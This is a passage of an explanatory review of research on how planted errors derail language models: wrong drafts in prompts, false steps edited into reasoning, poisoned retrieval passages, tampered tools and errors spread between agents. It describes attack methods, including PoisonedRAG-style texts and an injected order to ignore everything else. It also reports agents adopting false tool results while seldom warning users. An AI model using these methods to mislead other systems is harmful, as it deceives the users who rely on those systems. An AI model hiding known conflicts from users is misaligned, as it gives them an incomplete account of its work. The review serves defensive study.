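| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% | 48.9% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% | 62.6% | 28% |

Cheng and colleagues stress that the warning label does not remove the effect, and no model in the table recovered all of its lost accuracy. But three of the six recovered at least three-quarters of it (last column, calculated from their figures). For those models, most of the harm on this task apparently came from accepting a bad draft.

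On AIME 2025, the label helped the Nemotron and Qwen models but did not help GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 17.7%. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label (34.1%) than without it (55.29%). Both GPT-OSS models had also scored higher without an instruction to check the draft, so they may perform worse with elaborate instructions about a draft, regardless of their content.

On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models scored higher with a wrong draft labelled as such than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues note that this benchmark depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. Ruling out one option also makes a multiple-choice question easier, which could also explain the higher scores. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether the draft still influenced the models' answers.

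Cheng and colleagues also looked at cases where the model had declared the draft incorrect. In those cases, the Nemotron models often did better than they had without a draft. On AIME 2025, Nemotron-7B scored 83.1%, compared with 67.8% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% without a draft, so it frequently identified the draft as wrong and still failed. As Cheng and colleagues point out, selecting these cases favours attempts in which the model was already reasoning well. The failures of GPT-OSS-20B are therefore stronger evidence than the successes of Nemotron. On the Game of 24, solutions generally still resembled the rejected drafts.

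A correct verdict in the output is therefore weak reassurance to a user or a monitor.

### From accidental drafts to planted ones

An attacker who wanted to exploit contextual drag could generate many wrong solutions, test them on a copy of the target model and keep the one that misled it most often, rather than relying on whatever mistakes a model happened to make. Cheng and colleagues did not try this, so their results may understate what a determined attacker could do with a hard problem. They acknowledge that their analysis could help people craft misleading "solutions" of this kind.

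These experiments may also overstate the danger from a single false line. The drafts were complete solutions that ended in a wrong answer, so they combined false steps, a false conclusion and a ready-made approach. SEED's changed-problem version combines false steps and a false conclusion. Its altered-step version is closer to a single false line such as "14 × 36 = 494", and was less successful than the changed-problem version on every model in the table of MATH and GSM8K results.

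Neither study measured how often the model gave the specific wrong answer that the false working led to, although SEED's changed-problem version sets that answer in advance.

Cheng and colleagues also tried up to four drafts at once, mixing right and wrong ones. Accuracy fell further with more wrong drafts, and some models struggled when wrong drafts outnumbered right ones. In a system that collects solutions from several models before writing a final answer, an attacker who controls one contributor would therefore have less influence than one who controls most of them. Moving the draft does not reliably protect the model. Putting the question first and the draft in the middle of the prompt raised Nemotron-32B's score on HMMT 2025 from 65.48% to 73.81%, but the same change cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on a code-reasoning task from 81.02% to 55.49%.

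Some systems feed a model's answer back to it as the draft for another attempt. Cheng and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, starting from its own unassisted answer, and its accuracy declined over successive rounds. Taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved accuracy. Under the formula for repeated revision, accuracy can decline when a model abandons right answers too often. An attacker who plants one wrong draft at the start of such a loop might need no further access, because the model's next wrong answer becomes the next draft.

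## Experiments that alter a model's own reasoning part-way

A model can treat a draft in its prompt as somebody else's work. Researchers can also put an error into the model's own reasoning. They stop the model part-way through a problem, change a step, and let it continue as if it had written every word. In the storeroom problem, the model might have got as far as "10 × 36 = 360 and 4 × 36 = 144". The researchers add "so 14 × 36 = 494" and restart it. The model may then go on to 407, or redo the sum and reach 417.

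An attacker could alter a model's reasoning part-way only by hosting the model or using a service that accepts a prefill inside its reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) because users could not access those models' thinking. Anyone who hosts a model could also rewrite its final answer, so the method is mainly useful for measurement, because researchers know exactly what is wrong in the reasoning and where.

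### Added mistakes before reasoning models

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the method before there were reasoning models, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They corrupted a model's written reasoning to test whether it reflects how the model reaches its answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. Peng and colleagues later compared this "Adding Mistake" method with SEED.

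Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. A second model rewrote one sentence in a chain to include a mistake, and the assistant then wrote the rest and chose an answer. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20% in the assistant's reasoning. The assistant worked out 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct answer, 7.2%.

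Averaged over the different positions of the mistake, the answer changed roughly 52% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but only 7% of the time on a set of easy school science questions. Lanham and colleagues saw a high figure as good news because it meant that the reasoning affected the answer. An attacker could exploit that same effect. However, a changed answer was not always a right answer turned wrong, since the model got only 43% of the AQuA questions right to begin with. Some answers would probably also have changed without the mistake, because the model chose its words partly at random.

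The differences between tasks are more informative. On the easy science questions, the model scored 96% with or without written reasoning, so it hardly needed the step that the researchers corrupted. A planted error should do more harm the more a model needs written reasoning to reach the answer.

### One altered step in nine reasoning models

Alexander von Recum, Leander Girrbach and Zeynep Akata ran a far larger test on reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They used nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. Software cut each model's correct reasoning at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations of each altered version, for a total of 168,000 per model.

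The researchers designed three of the changes to mislead: a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic. Two more added noise, one with random characters and the other with a paragraph from Wikipedia. They intended the last two, a correct next step from another model and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far, to be harmless.

The correct step is a good control because it interrupts the model in much the same way as a false fact does, but without introducing anything untrue. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

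| Model | True step, at 10% | False fact, at 10% | False fact, at 90% | Paraphrase, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 86.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 94.5% | 99.1% | 77.9% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 80.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 91.9% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
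| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 83.2% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% |

Most models recovered from the false fact almost every time. Eight of the nine scored within 1.4 percentage points of their result in the control, where the step was true, and four of those eight scored higher with the false fact.

The smallest model recovered least often, but it also scored only 85.1% after a true step, so much of its apparent weakness is the inconsistency that Feng and colleagues found in small models. False facts did more harm early than late in most models, but this may partly be because a model that has nearly finished has less left to get wrong. The smallest model's score after a true step also rose, from 85.1% at the 10% point to 96.2% at the 90% point.

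A wrong next step, which resembles the planted 494 more than an invented fact does, was slightly more harmful than an invented fact. At the 10% point, it lowered the smallest model's score by 3.5 percentage points relative to a true step, and no other model lost more than 1.6. Repeating the attack made more difference. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. The smallest model fell from 63.4% with one wrong step to 45.6% with five, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 94.2% to 84.9%. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still scored 99.1% with five.

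Some of the planted errors were very weak tests of recovery. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The invented fact was that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. For 23, that would make 9 × 23 equal 513 instead of 207. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the question. The paper's example of a wrong next step for the same problem is true, since it only restates the question. If many of the "errors" were like this, the recovery rates are too high.

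Feng and colleagues tested two of the same models with false equations in the user's question. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 16.6% of its accuracy, and the 14-billion-parameter one lost 6.6%. With an early false fact in their own reasoning, the smaller model lost only 2.6% and the larger lost nothing, measured against the true-step control. This fits the idea that models treat a user's equations as part of the request, but the two tests used different problems and different errors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

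### What recovery costs

Recovering from an error can take extra reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each altered chain of thought with the original, excluding the inserted text, and averaged the changes over all five points.

| Model | After a true step | After a false fact | After a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +66% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | +15% | −60% |
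| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5% | +21% | −61% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9% | +21% | +238% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +15% | −62% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +392% | +331% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5% | +20% | −35% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | +11% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +18% | −44% |

After a false fact, eight of the models wrote 11% to 66% more than they had originally. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote 392% more, but it wrote 404% more after a true step, so the interruption itself seems to have caused the increase. For the other eight models, subtracting the increase after a true step leaves 52 percentage points for the smallest and between 5 and 17 for the rest.

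An operator would struggle to notice such a small increase. Irrelevant text would work better for an attacker who wanted to run up a bill, since the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened reasoning by at least 53% in every model and by 665% in the smallest. False facts also lengthened reasoning more when inserted late, by an average of 75% at the 90% point and 45% at the 10% point, although Phi's results inflate both averages.

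### Doubt, and the damage from a paraphrase

Von Recum and colleagues attribute recovery largely to expressions of doubt. They used a language model to check whether each of the 20 sentences after a change suggested that the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share jumped right after most kinds of change and returned to normal within about five sentences. The largest group of sentences expressing doubt was variations on "Wait, no."

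Doubt was slightly more common in continuations that ended in the right answer. This doesn't prove that doubt caused the recovery, because an error obvious enough to provoke doubt may also be easy to repair. Models sometimes doubted true statements too. After a correct step from another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. The researchers also tried to induce doubt by adding "Wait" after the inserted text. This raised recovery from false facts on logic problems by at most about one percentage point, though recovery was already close to its maximum.

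The paraphrase was meant to be harmless but did more damage than the false fact. At the 10% point, six of the nine models scored 6 to 19 percentage points lower after a paraphrase than after a true step. Some paraphrases may have lost content. GPT-5.1 compared 100 of the mathematics paraphrases with the originals and judged 93 of them equivalent, so lost content could explain part of the damage but probably not a drop of 15 points or more.

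Von Recum and colleagues think the cause was the change in style. Reasoning models write hesitantly, with phrases like "hmm" and "let me see". The paraphrasing model turned this into confident prose, in which only 6.8% of sentences expressed doubt. The reasoning models then continued in the same style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. On this account, they checked less, stopped sooner and made more mistakes.

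The explanation fits the three models that shortened their reasoning by about 60%, but it fits others less well. QwQ-32B shortened its reasoning by 44% and lost almost nothing at the 10% point, while Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote more than three times as much as before and lost 19 points at the same point. The comparison with the false fact is also uneven, because the paraphrase replaced everything the model had written so far, while the false fact affected only one step.

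Lanham and colleagues had also paraphrased a model's reasoning in 2023 and found that accuracy barely changed. Their model wrote about four plain sentences per question, so the reasoning probably contained little hesitation for a paraphrase to remove.

An attacker who can edit a model's reasoning could combine the two changes, first rewriting the reasoning as confident prose and then adding a false line in the same style. If doubt protects models, this should be more effective than either change alone, but von Recum and colleagues tested the changes only separately.

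### False results that models adopted

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found that a much smaller change did more harm. They took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits only in the results at the end of its calculations. For example, R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. They changed one 8 to a 9, which added a million to a product of about 160 trillion.

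They then gave five reasoning models, including R1 itself, the question followed by the altered reasoning, which was introduced with the words "Below is your previous thought." Each model was tested only on problems it had already solved unaided. The models read the altered text in the prompt and then started a new chain of thought, so the test is closer to showing them a draft and telling them they wrote it than to a true mid-reasoning edit.

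Cui and colleagues call the effect "compromising thought" and measure it with a rate that takes some care to read:

*r* = *D*ₜ / (2*D*ₜ − *D*꜀).

Here *D*ₜ is the number of digits the researchers changed, and *D*꜀ is the number of digits in the model's output that match the changes instead of the correct result. If the researchers change one digit and the model copies it, *r* is 1. If the model gives the correct digit instead, *r* is 0.5, so 0.5 is a perfect score and does not mean that the model copied half of the errors. When a model's confusion spread to more digits than the researchers had changed, they set *r* to 2.

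On word problems with one changed digit, the average rate was 1.00 for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao, 0.67 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.50 for o3-mini. Unless some cases scored 2, the first three models copied the false digit every time, o1 did so about a third of the time and o3-mini never did. There were only six word problems, so o1's third is about two problems. The rate excludes cases in which R1 stopped thinking and gave no final answer, which a user would regard as failures.

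Models detected the error more readily when the researchers changed more digits. In the addition problems, they also resisted the error better when the researchers deleted R1's reflections on its own work. Those reflections may have made it look as though R1 had already checked the false result, but the study did not test this.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models on school word problems. They gave each model the opening steps of a reference solution and asked it to finish, once with a correct opening and once with a corrupted one. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of corruption. The runs with a correct opening provide the control that Peng and colleagues' SEED experiments lacked.

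A wrong equation lowered accuracy the most, from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini. Large models lost much less. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92% and Qwen3-235B from 99% to 96%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained one point. The paper marks only the losses of Ministral 3B and Gemma as statistically significant, but Llama's fall from 96 to 61 correct answers out of 100 is far too large to be chance.

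Many of the equations were absurd, which makes the small models' losses more surprising. One solution contained "9 × 4 = 15" and another "40 − 7 = 89". Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and used 33. GPT-4o-mini received "42 + 14 = 54" in a problem about buttons, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

The other four corruptions had smaller effects. Changing the units in the working lowered scores by 8.6 percentage points on average, but some of that drop is a scoring problem, because many questions did not specify a unit and 14,400 seconds is the same as four hours. Placing a false equation attributed to the problem's author next to the correct one lowered scores by 2.8 points, and skipping steps lowered them by 2.2.

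Irrelevant padding lowered scores by only 0.4 points. This suggests that extra text does little harm by itself, which would help in interpreting the many experiments that lack this control. However, the padded solution that Aravindan and Kejriwal print as an example already includes the final answer, so a model could do well by copying it.

### Misleading openings

Yang and colleagues put text at the very start of the models' own reasoning, so the models had no earlier working to return to. They wrote or collected four kinds of opening: vague rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a failed attempt at the question itself. The failed attempts came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ended in a wrong answer. They mainly tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

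All four kinds of opening lowered accuracy, by as much as 92%. Rambling did the least harm. The failed attempts and the full-length solutions to altered questions were among the most harmful, which is consistent with the harm that complete wrong drafts cause when placed in a prompt.

The models often failed to recover from text that they could recognise as useless. When Yang and colleagues showed them the same openings and asked whether they helped answer the question, the large models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly but were much worse at spotting failed attempts. Von Recum and colleagues found stronger error detection on a benchmark where models have to identify the first wrong step in a solution. QwQ-32B caught 90.3% of the errors in multistep arithmetic, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4, an older model without reasoning training. On word sorting, though, QwQ-32B caught only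 53.2%.

Larger models also did worse than smaller ones when their reasoning began with a short unrelated passage. Given only the first tenth of an unrelated chain of thought, the smallest of the five distilled models scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The same pattern appeared in two other model families.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures. In 28, the model continued with the unrelated topic. In 29, it reconsidered at least once but only checked details of the wrong problem, so reconsidering helps only when it leads the model back to the question.

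### Why the results disagree

The four studies that tested models' resistance differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Whose working | Where the model reads it | Correct working before the error? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | The model's own | In its reasoning | Yes, 10% to 90% of a solution | Nearly complete recovery from false facts |
| Cui and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1's | In the prompt | Yes, the steps of the calculation | Three of five models adopted false digits |
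| Aravindan and Kejriwal | A reference solution's | In the prompt | Sometimes, a step or two | Large losses in small models only |
| Yang and colleagues | A different attempt or question | At the start of its reasoning | No | Large losses at every size |

Correct working before an error may help a model recover by giving it something to return to. Von Recum and colleagues partly tested this by varying where they inserted an unrelated sentence. EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered 48.7% of the time when the sentence came at the 10% point and 80.4% when it came at the 90% point. The distilled R1 models with 7 billion parameters or more recovered over 90% of the time even at the 10% point. Models from the same family did badly when Yang and colleagues put unrelated reasoning first, but that reasoning was at least a tenth of a chain of thought rather than a single sentence. QwQ-32B recovered less often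 as the insertion came later, falling from 96.6% to 87.7%. The false digits that Cui and colleagues planted also came after correct steps, so correct early working is not enough to protect a model.

Which model wrote the beginning of the reasoning seems to matter much less. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by having one model continue another's reasoning after a change 30% of the way through. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's reasoning, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own.

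The choice of problems could also favour recovery, but none of the four studies varied the problems to test this. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, including the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so most of the models were working well within their ability. This may explain much of the contrast with contextual drag, which Cheng and colleagues measured on problems that strong models often got wrong. It doesn't explain the losses that Aravindan and Kejriwal found, because their school problems were easier still and most of their small models solved nearly all of them when given a correct opening.

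An error that fits its surroundings should be harder to catch. The invented facts came from another model and often contradicted the question, while a changed digit in a fifteen-digit product looks like every other digit. Models resist better when more digits are wrong, which supports this explanation but only partly tests it, because a single wrong digit is also harder to check. The model has to redo the multiplication to find it. A proper test would plant the same false statement in several styles, from one that matches the model's own writing to one that clearly doesn't.

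Researchers have tested model size more thoroughly than the other explanations, and larger models generally did better with false facts and equations. When the smallest model in von Recum and colleagues' study took over QwQ-32B's reasoning, it recovered only 67.1% of the time, so having better reasoning to continue from did little to help a weak model. But models of different sizes also differ in training. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, which lost so much accuracy after one wrong equation, are not reasoning models, and some reasoning models of similar size recovered from nearly every false fact. Larger models also did worse than smaller ones with short unrelated openings. No reasoning model in the two studies that edited reasoning directly had more than 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

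## Errors carried by documents and tools: system tests and case reports

Most of the experiments so far placed the error directly in the prompt or in the model's reasoning. An outsider is more likely to control a document a system looks up or a tool an agent calls. An error planted there has to pass through more steps before it does harm, but it may look more trustworthy when it arrives.

### How 494 could reach the model

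Many systems answer questions by retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each one into a numerical form called an embedding. It converts each question in the same way, then adds the passages with the most similar embeddings, often five passages, to the model's context.

Suppose the storeroom keeps thousands of notes, and someone asks how many bolts are left. The clerk's line "14 × 36 = 494" can affect the answer only if it is in one of the five passages the software retrieves. A bare equation has little in common with the question, so passages about bolts and stock would probably rank above it. Even if the note is retrieved, another passage may contradict it.

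An agent with the same problem might call a calculator instead. It sends "14 × 36", and software adds the result to the context. If someone has tampered with the calculator, it returns 494 instead of 504 and gives no error message. Researchers call this a silent tool error. The wrong result doesn't have to be selected over other passages to enter the context, and it answers exactly the question the agent asked.

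### False facts in a searchable collection

Much of the research on planted documents began with PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds texts to the collection that the retrieval software searches. One part of each text gets the software to retrieve it, and the other part supports the wrong answer. In the simplest version, the first part repeats the question, according to *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter against such texts. *TRIS* reports a success rate above 90% with five planted texts per question.

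That rate may depend on how little other text the model could read. *One Shot Dominance* (2025), a later study of the same kind of attack, used a system that retrieves five passages per question, so five planted texts could take every slot and leave no true passage to compare them with. The model might still know from training who runs Apple, but it could not know how many bolts are in a box. The attacker also has to guess the question fairly closely, but one successful guess can work repeatedly because planted text can persist across queries and sessions, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

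Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested whether reasoning models resist these attacks better. They chose 100 questions with definite answers from a collection of about 8.8 million passages. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, with a Qwen model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave the wrong answer that the attacker had chosen, which is the measure that matters to the storeroom thief. They calculated it as

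success rate = P(retrieved) × P(chosen answer | retrieved).

| Planted text | Retrieved | Overall success, ordinary model | Overall success, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence stating the false answer | 99% | 32% | 24% |
| An order to give the false answer | 99% | 34% | 25% |
| An order to ignore everything else and give the false answer | 95% | 65% | 32% |
| A false passage in the style of PoisonedRAG | 99% | 58% | 51% |
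| A false passage written like a model's reasoning | 89% | 56% | 61% |

The strongest injected instruction succeeded half as often against the reasoning model, while the success rate of the PoisonedRAG-style passage fell by only seven percentage points. Resistance to injected instructions therefore seems to be a weak predictor of resistance to false facts.

Song and colleagues designed the last text in the table to resemble the model's own chain of thought, hoping the model would mistake it for reasoning it had already done. It was the most successful attack on the reasoning model, but it beat the PoisonedRAG-style passage by ten questions out of 100. Its results on the two models differed by only five questions, which could easily be chance. All the attacks became less effective as the distilled models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

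The models could check a planted text against any true passages the software also retrieved. It is unclear how often they could do this, because the researchers generated five planted texts for each question to make retrieval more likely, and these may have replaced some true passages.

In these tests the planted text stated the final answer. *RAG Safety* (2025) comes closer to planting a false intermediate fact. It studied systems that look up facts in a knowledge graph, which stores them as links between items. In the storeroom, one link might say that the bolts come in box type B, and another that type B holds 36. An attacker could add a link saying that the bolts come in type C, which holds 34. The model would then follow one false link and one true link to a wrong count.

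The researchers inserted false links that completed a path to a wrong answer, and they report that the attack worked against four systems on two benchmarks. They attribute the weakness mainly to the retrieval stage, which had no good way to tell false links from true ones. Adding more false links did not reliably strengthen the attack, so a single well-placed link may be enough.

### Tools that return a wrong value

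*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 300 short equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each given with the output of a broken calculator. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below the models' best results without a calculator. The models often copied the wrong output and made up a justification for it. When they had to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 still got only 46% right, but GPT-4 got 86% and Gemini 1.5 got 93%. The "calculator" was a few lines of text in the prompt, so the models never called a tool themselves.

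In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as agents that called their tools themselves. The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search, solved 300 arithmetic problems using a tool that runs code, and summarized 45 documents with a second model as an assistant. The researchers replaced the relevant part of each tool's output with something false but plausible. In arithmetic, they multiplied or divided each result by a factor of up to two and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

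The adoption rate is how often the false content appeared in the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table shows both rates for some of the models.

| Model | Search: adoption | Arithmetic: accuracy without the tool | Arithmetic: adoption | Arithmetic: override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
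| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4% | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0% | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | 85.3% | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 63.1% | 87.6% | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7% | 68.8% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.7% | 91.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1% | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
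| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.7% | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 68.0% | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

GPT-5.4-nano could solve nearly all the arithmetic problems without help, but it reported the tool's false result on most of them. The two Qwen pairs isolate the effect of reasoning fairly well, since the models in each pair are the same size and come from the same developer. The thinking versions adopted fewer false results with both tools, but their override rates were slightly higher with the assistant that summarised documents.

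These models readily accept errors like a false product of 494, which has the right sign and is only 2% too low. Across all the arithmetic problems, models adopted about half of the false results that kept the right sign, even on problems they could solve.

The models had limited ways to check for errors. The researchers assigned each question one false answer and wrote it into the search results, so a second search would not reveal the error. An attacker who controls a single web page could not do this, so the search figures probably overstate that attacker's chances. The program that ran code altered every number it printed, but a model could still do the arithmetic itself.

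The source of a false number also strongly affected whether models adopted it. Yang and colleagues tested six models and found that they adopted false arithmetic 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. For search results, the two rates were almost equal. This suggests that a model is much more likely to accept 494 from a corrupt calculator than from a clerk's note. The comparison is imperfect because the conditions also differed in whether the model had tools to use. Feng and colleagues found that equations from users did much more harm, but those users had vouched for the equations.

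The models often detected that something was wrong. When the two Qwen thinking models adopted false arithmetic, 88% to 96% of their chains of thought mentioned a conflict and 64% to 73% mentioned the correct value. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted false search or arithmetic results included a warning to the user.

Some tasks required two tools, one to look up a fact and the other to use it in a calculation. Six models averaged over 98% accuracy on 54 such tasks when the tools returned correct outputs, but accuracy fell to between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones. The looked-up fact was an intermediate one, as in a planted-error attack, but an attacker would have needed control of both tools.

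In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) corrupted at most one tool result per problem, nearly always the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 got all 28 of its scored problems right when no tool result was corrupted, but only 21 of 29 when one was. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 31 of 31 to 22 of 27. The problems were easy enough to do mentally, but the instructions told the models to use tools "rather than doing arithmetic or algebra by hand", which discouraged the most obvious check.

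In two versions of the test, the models could choose to ask for verification. They got 76 of 78 corrupted problems right when they checked the result in any way, and 12 of 31 when they did not. This comparison may overstate the benefit of checking, since models may check mostly when an error is easy to see. When software forced a review before the final answer, both models got every scored problem right, but in some cases they repeated the call and got the true value. A permanently corrupt calculator would have returned the same wrong value, 494, again.

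A data analysis agent can often look at the original figures as well as the tool's summary. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) left the source tables intact and changed only what the tool reported. In one example, the tool gave the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but attached it to the wrong store. Most tables had only a few rows, so reading them would have exposed the error.

A GPT model attempted 118 tasks in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. False results lowered its success rate from 99% to 67% in one framework, from 98% to 59% in another, and from 92% to 66% in the third. These falls understate the effect on agents that received a false result, because in 14% to 26% of the runs none reached the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on a set of 34 numerical tasks, but its success rate still fell from 100% to 68% in one framework.

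Tools can mislead an agent even when no attacker is involved. *ToolGate* (2026) examined ordinary mistakes by tools that help a model interpret images. When the tool was wrong and the model had been right before calling it, the model changed to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. That rate is far below the average override rates for plausible planted errors. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but part of the gap may arise because an attacker can choose an error that looks right.

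### Errors passed between agents

In a system of several agents, one agent's answer becomes part of another's context. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied the simplest case, in which one model writes a draft and a second reviews it. The reviewer also had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database description. To reduce the effect of lucky answers, the researchers counted a question as solvable only if the reviewer got it right without the draft in at least two of three attempts.

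The second model abandoned a correct answer on 297 of 2,667 solvable questions, or 11.1%. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and benchmark. These counts seem to include questions on which the draft was right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone should be higher. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers examined, the second model gave the same wrong answer as the draft. On a database task, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers after reading the draft but only two when it made the same number of attempts without one, so a second look alone was not the cause.

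Most of these errors were accidental, but the researchers also tested deliberate ones. They reversed the conclusions of correct drafts while keeping the citations and step-by-step format, and accuracy fell in all 11 combinations they tried. Relabelling the draft as unverified tool output made no clear difference. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that false arithmetic was much more persuasive when it came from a tool, but labelling a draft as tool output is different from giving the agent a result it requested.

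A false claim can then spread through a larger group. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like an infection. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the chance that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. In the next round it is

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + [1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)]*f*ᵢ(*t*),

where *f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏[1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*)], and the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. Here *β* is the chance that one message passes the claim on, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it. Suppose an agent that has not used 494 reads messages from two agents that have. With *β* = 0.37, the chance that it adopts 494 in the next round is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

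Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups arranged in four ways. Their estimates of *β* ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, but *δ* was never above 0.025, so agents almost never gave up the claim once they had adopted it. The average share of agents relying on it by the end was 82% to 100%. Xie and colleagues report that one planted claim could lead to widespread failure. But their formula measures how far the claim spreads, not how often the group's final answer is wrong. It also treats each message as an independent chance to mislead, which may exaggerate the effect of several messages that repeat the same note.

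Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measure how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combine those responses along the path that messages take to predict how errors spread. In six arrangements of agents built on Qwen models, the predicted and measured spread had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Such predictions could help an attacker find the best place to plant an error or a developer find the best place to add a check.

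*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) had some agents introduce hard-to-notice mistakes, and coding performance fell by 22.6%. Semantic errors did more damage than syntax errors, and corrupting more messages did more damage than putting more errors into each one.

Agents can fail to use evidence that is in their context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs with accidental faults. In 90% of the 29 runs from one multi-agent system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents had not used it. Because the study included only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents catch such errors in time.

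### False examples in a system prompt

A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before every user's question. A false line there can affect every conversation in which it is relevant, so an error about a general fact, such as a line stating that a gross is 136, would do the most damage.

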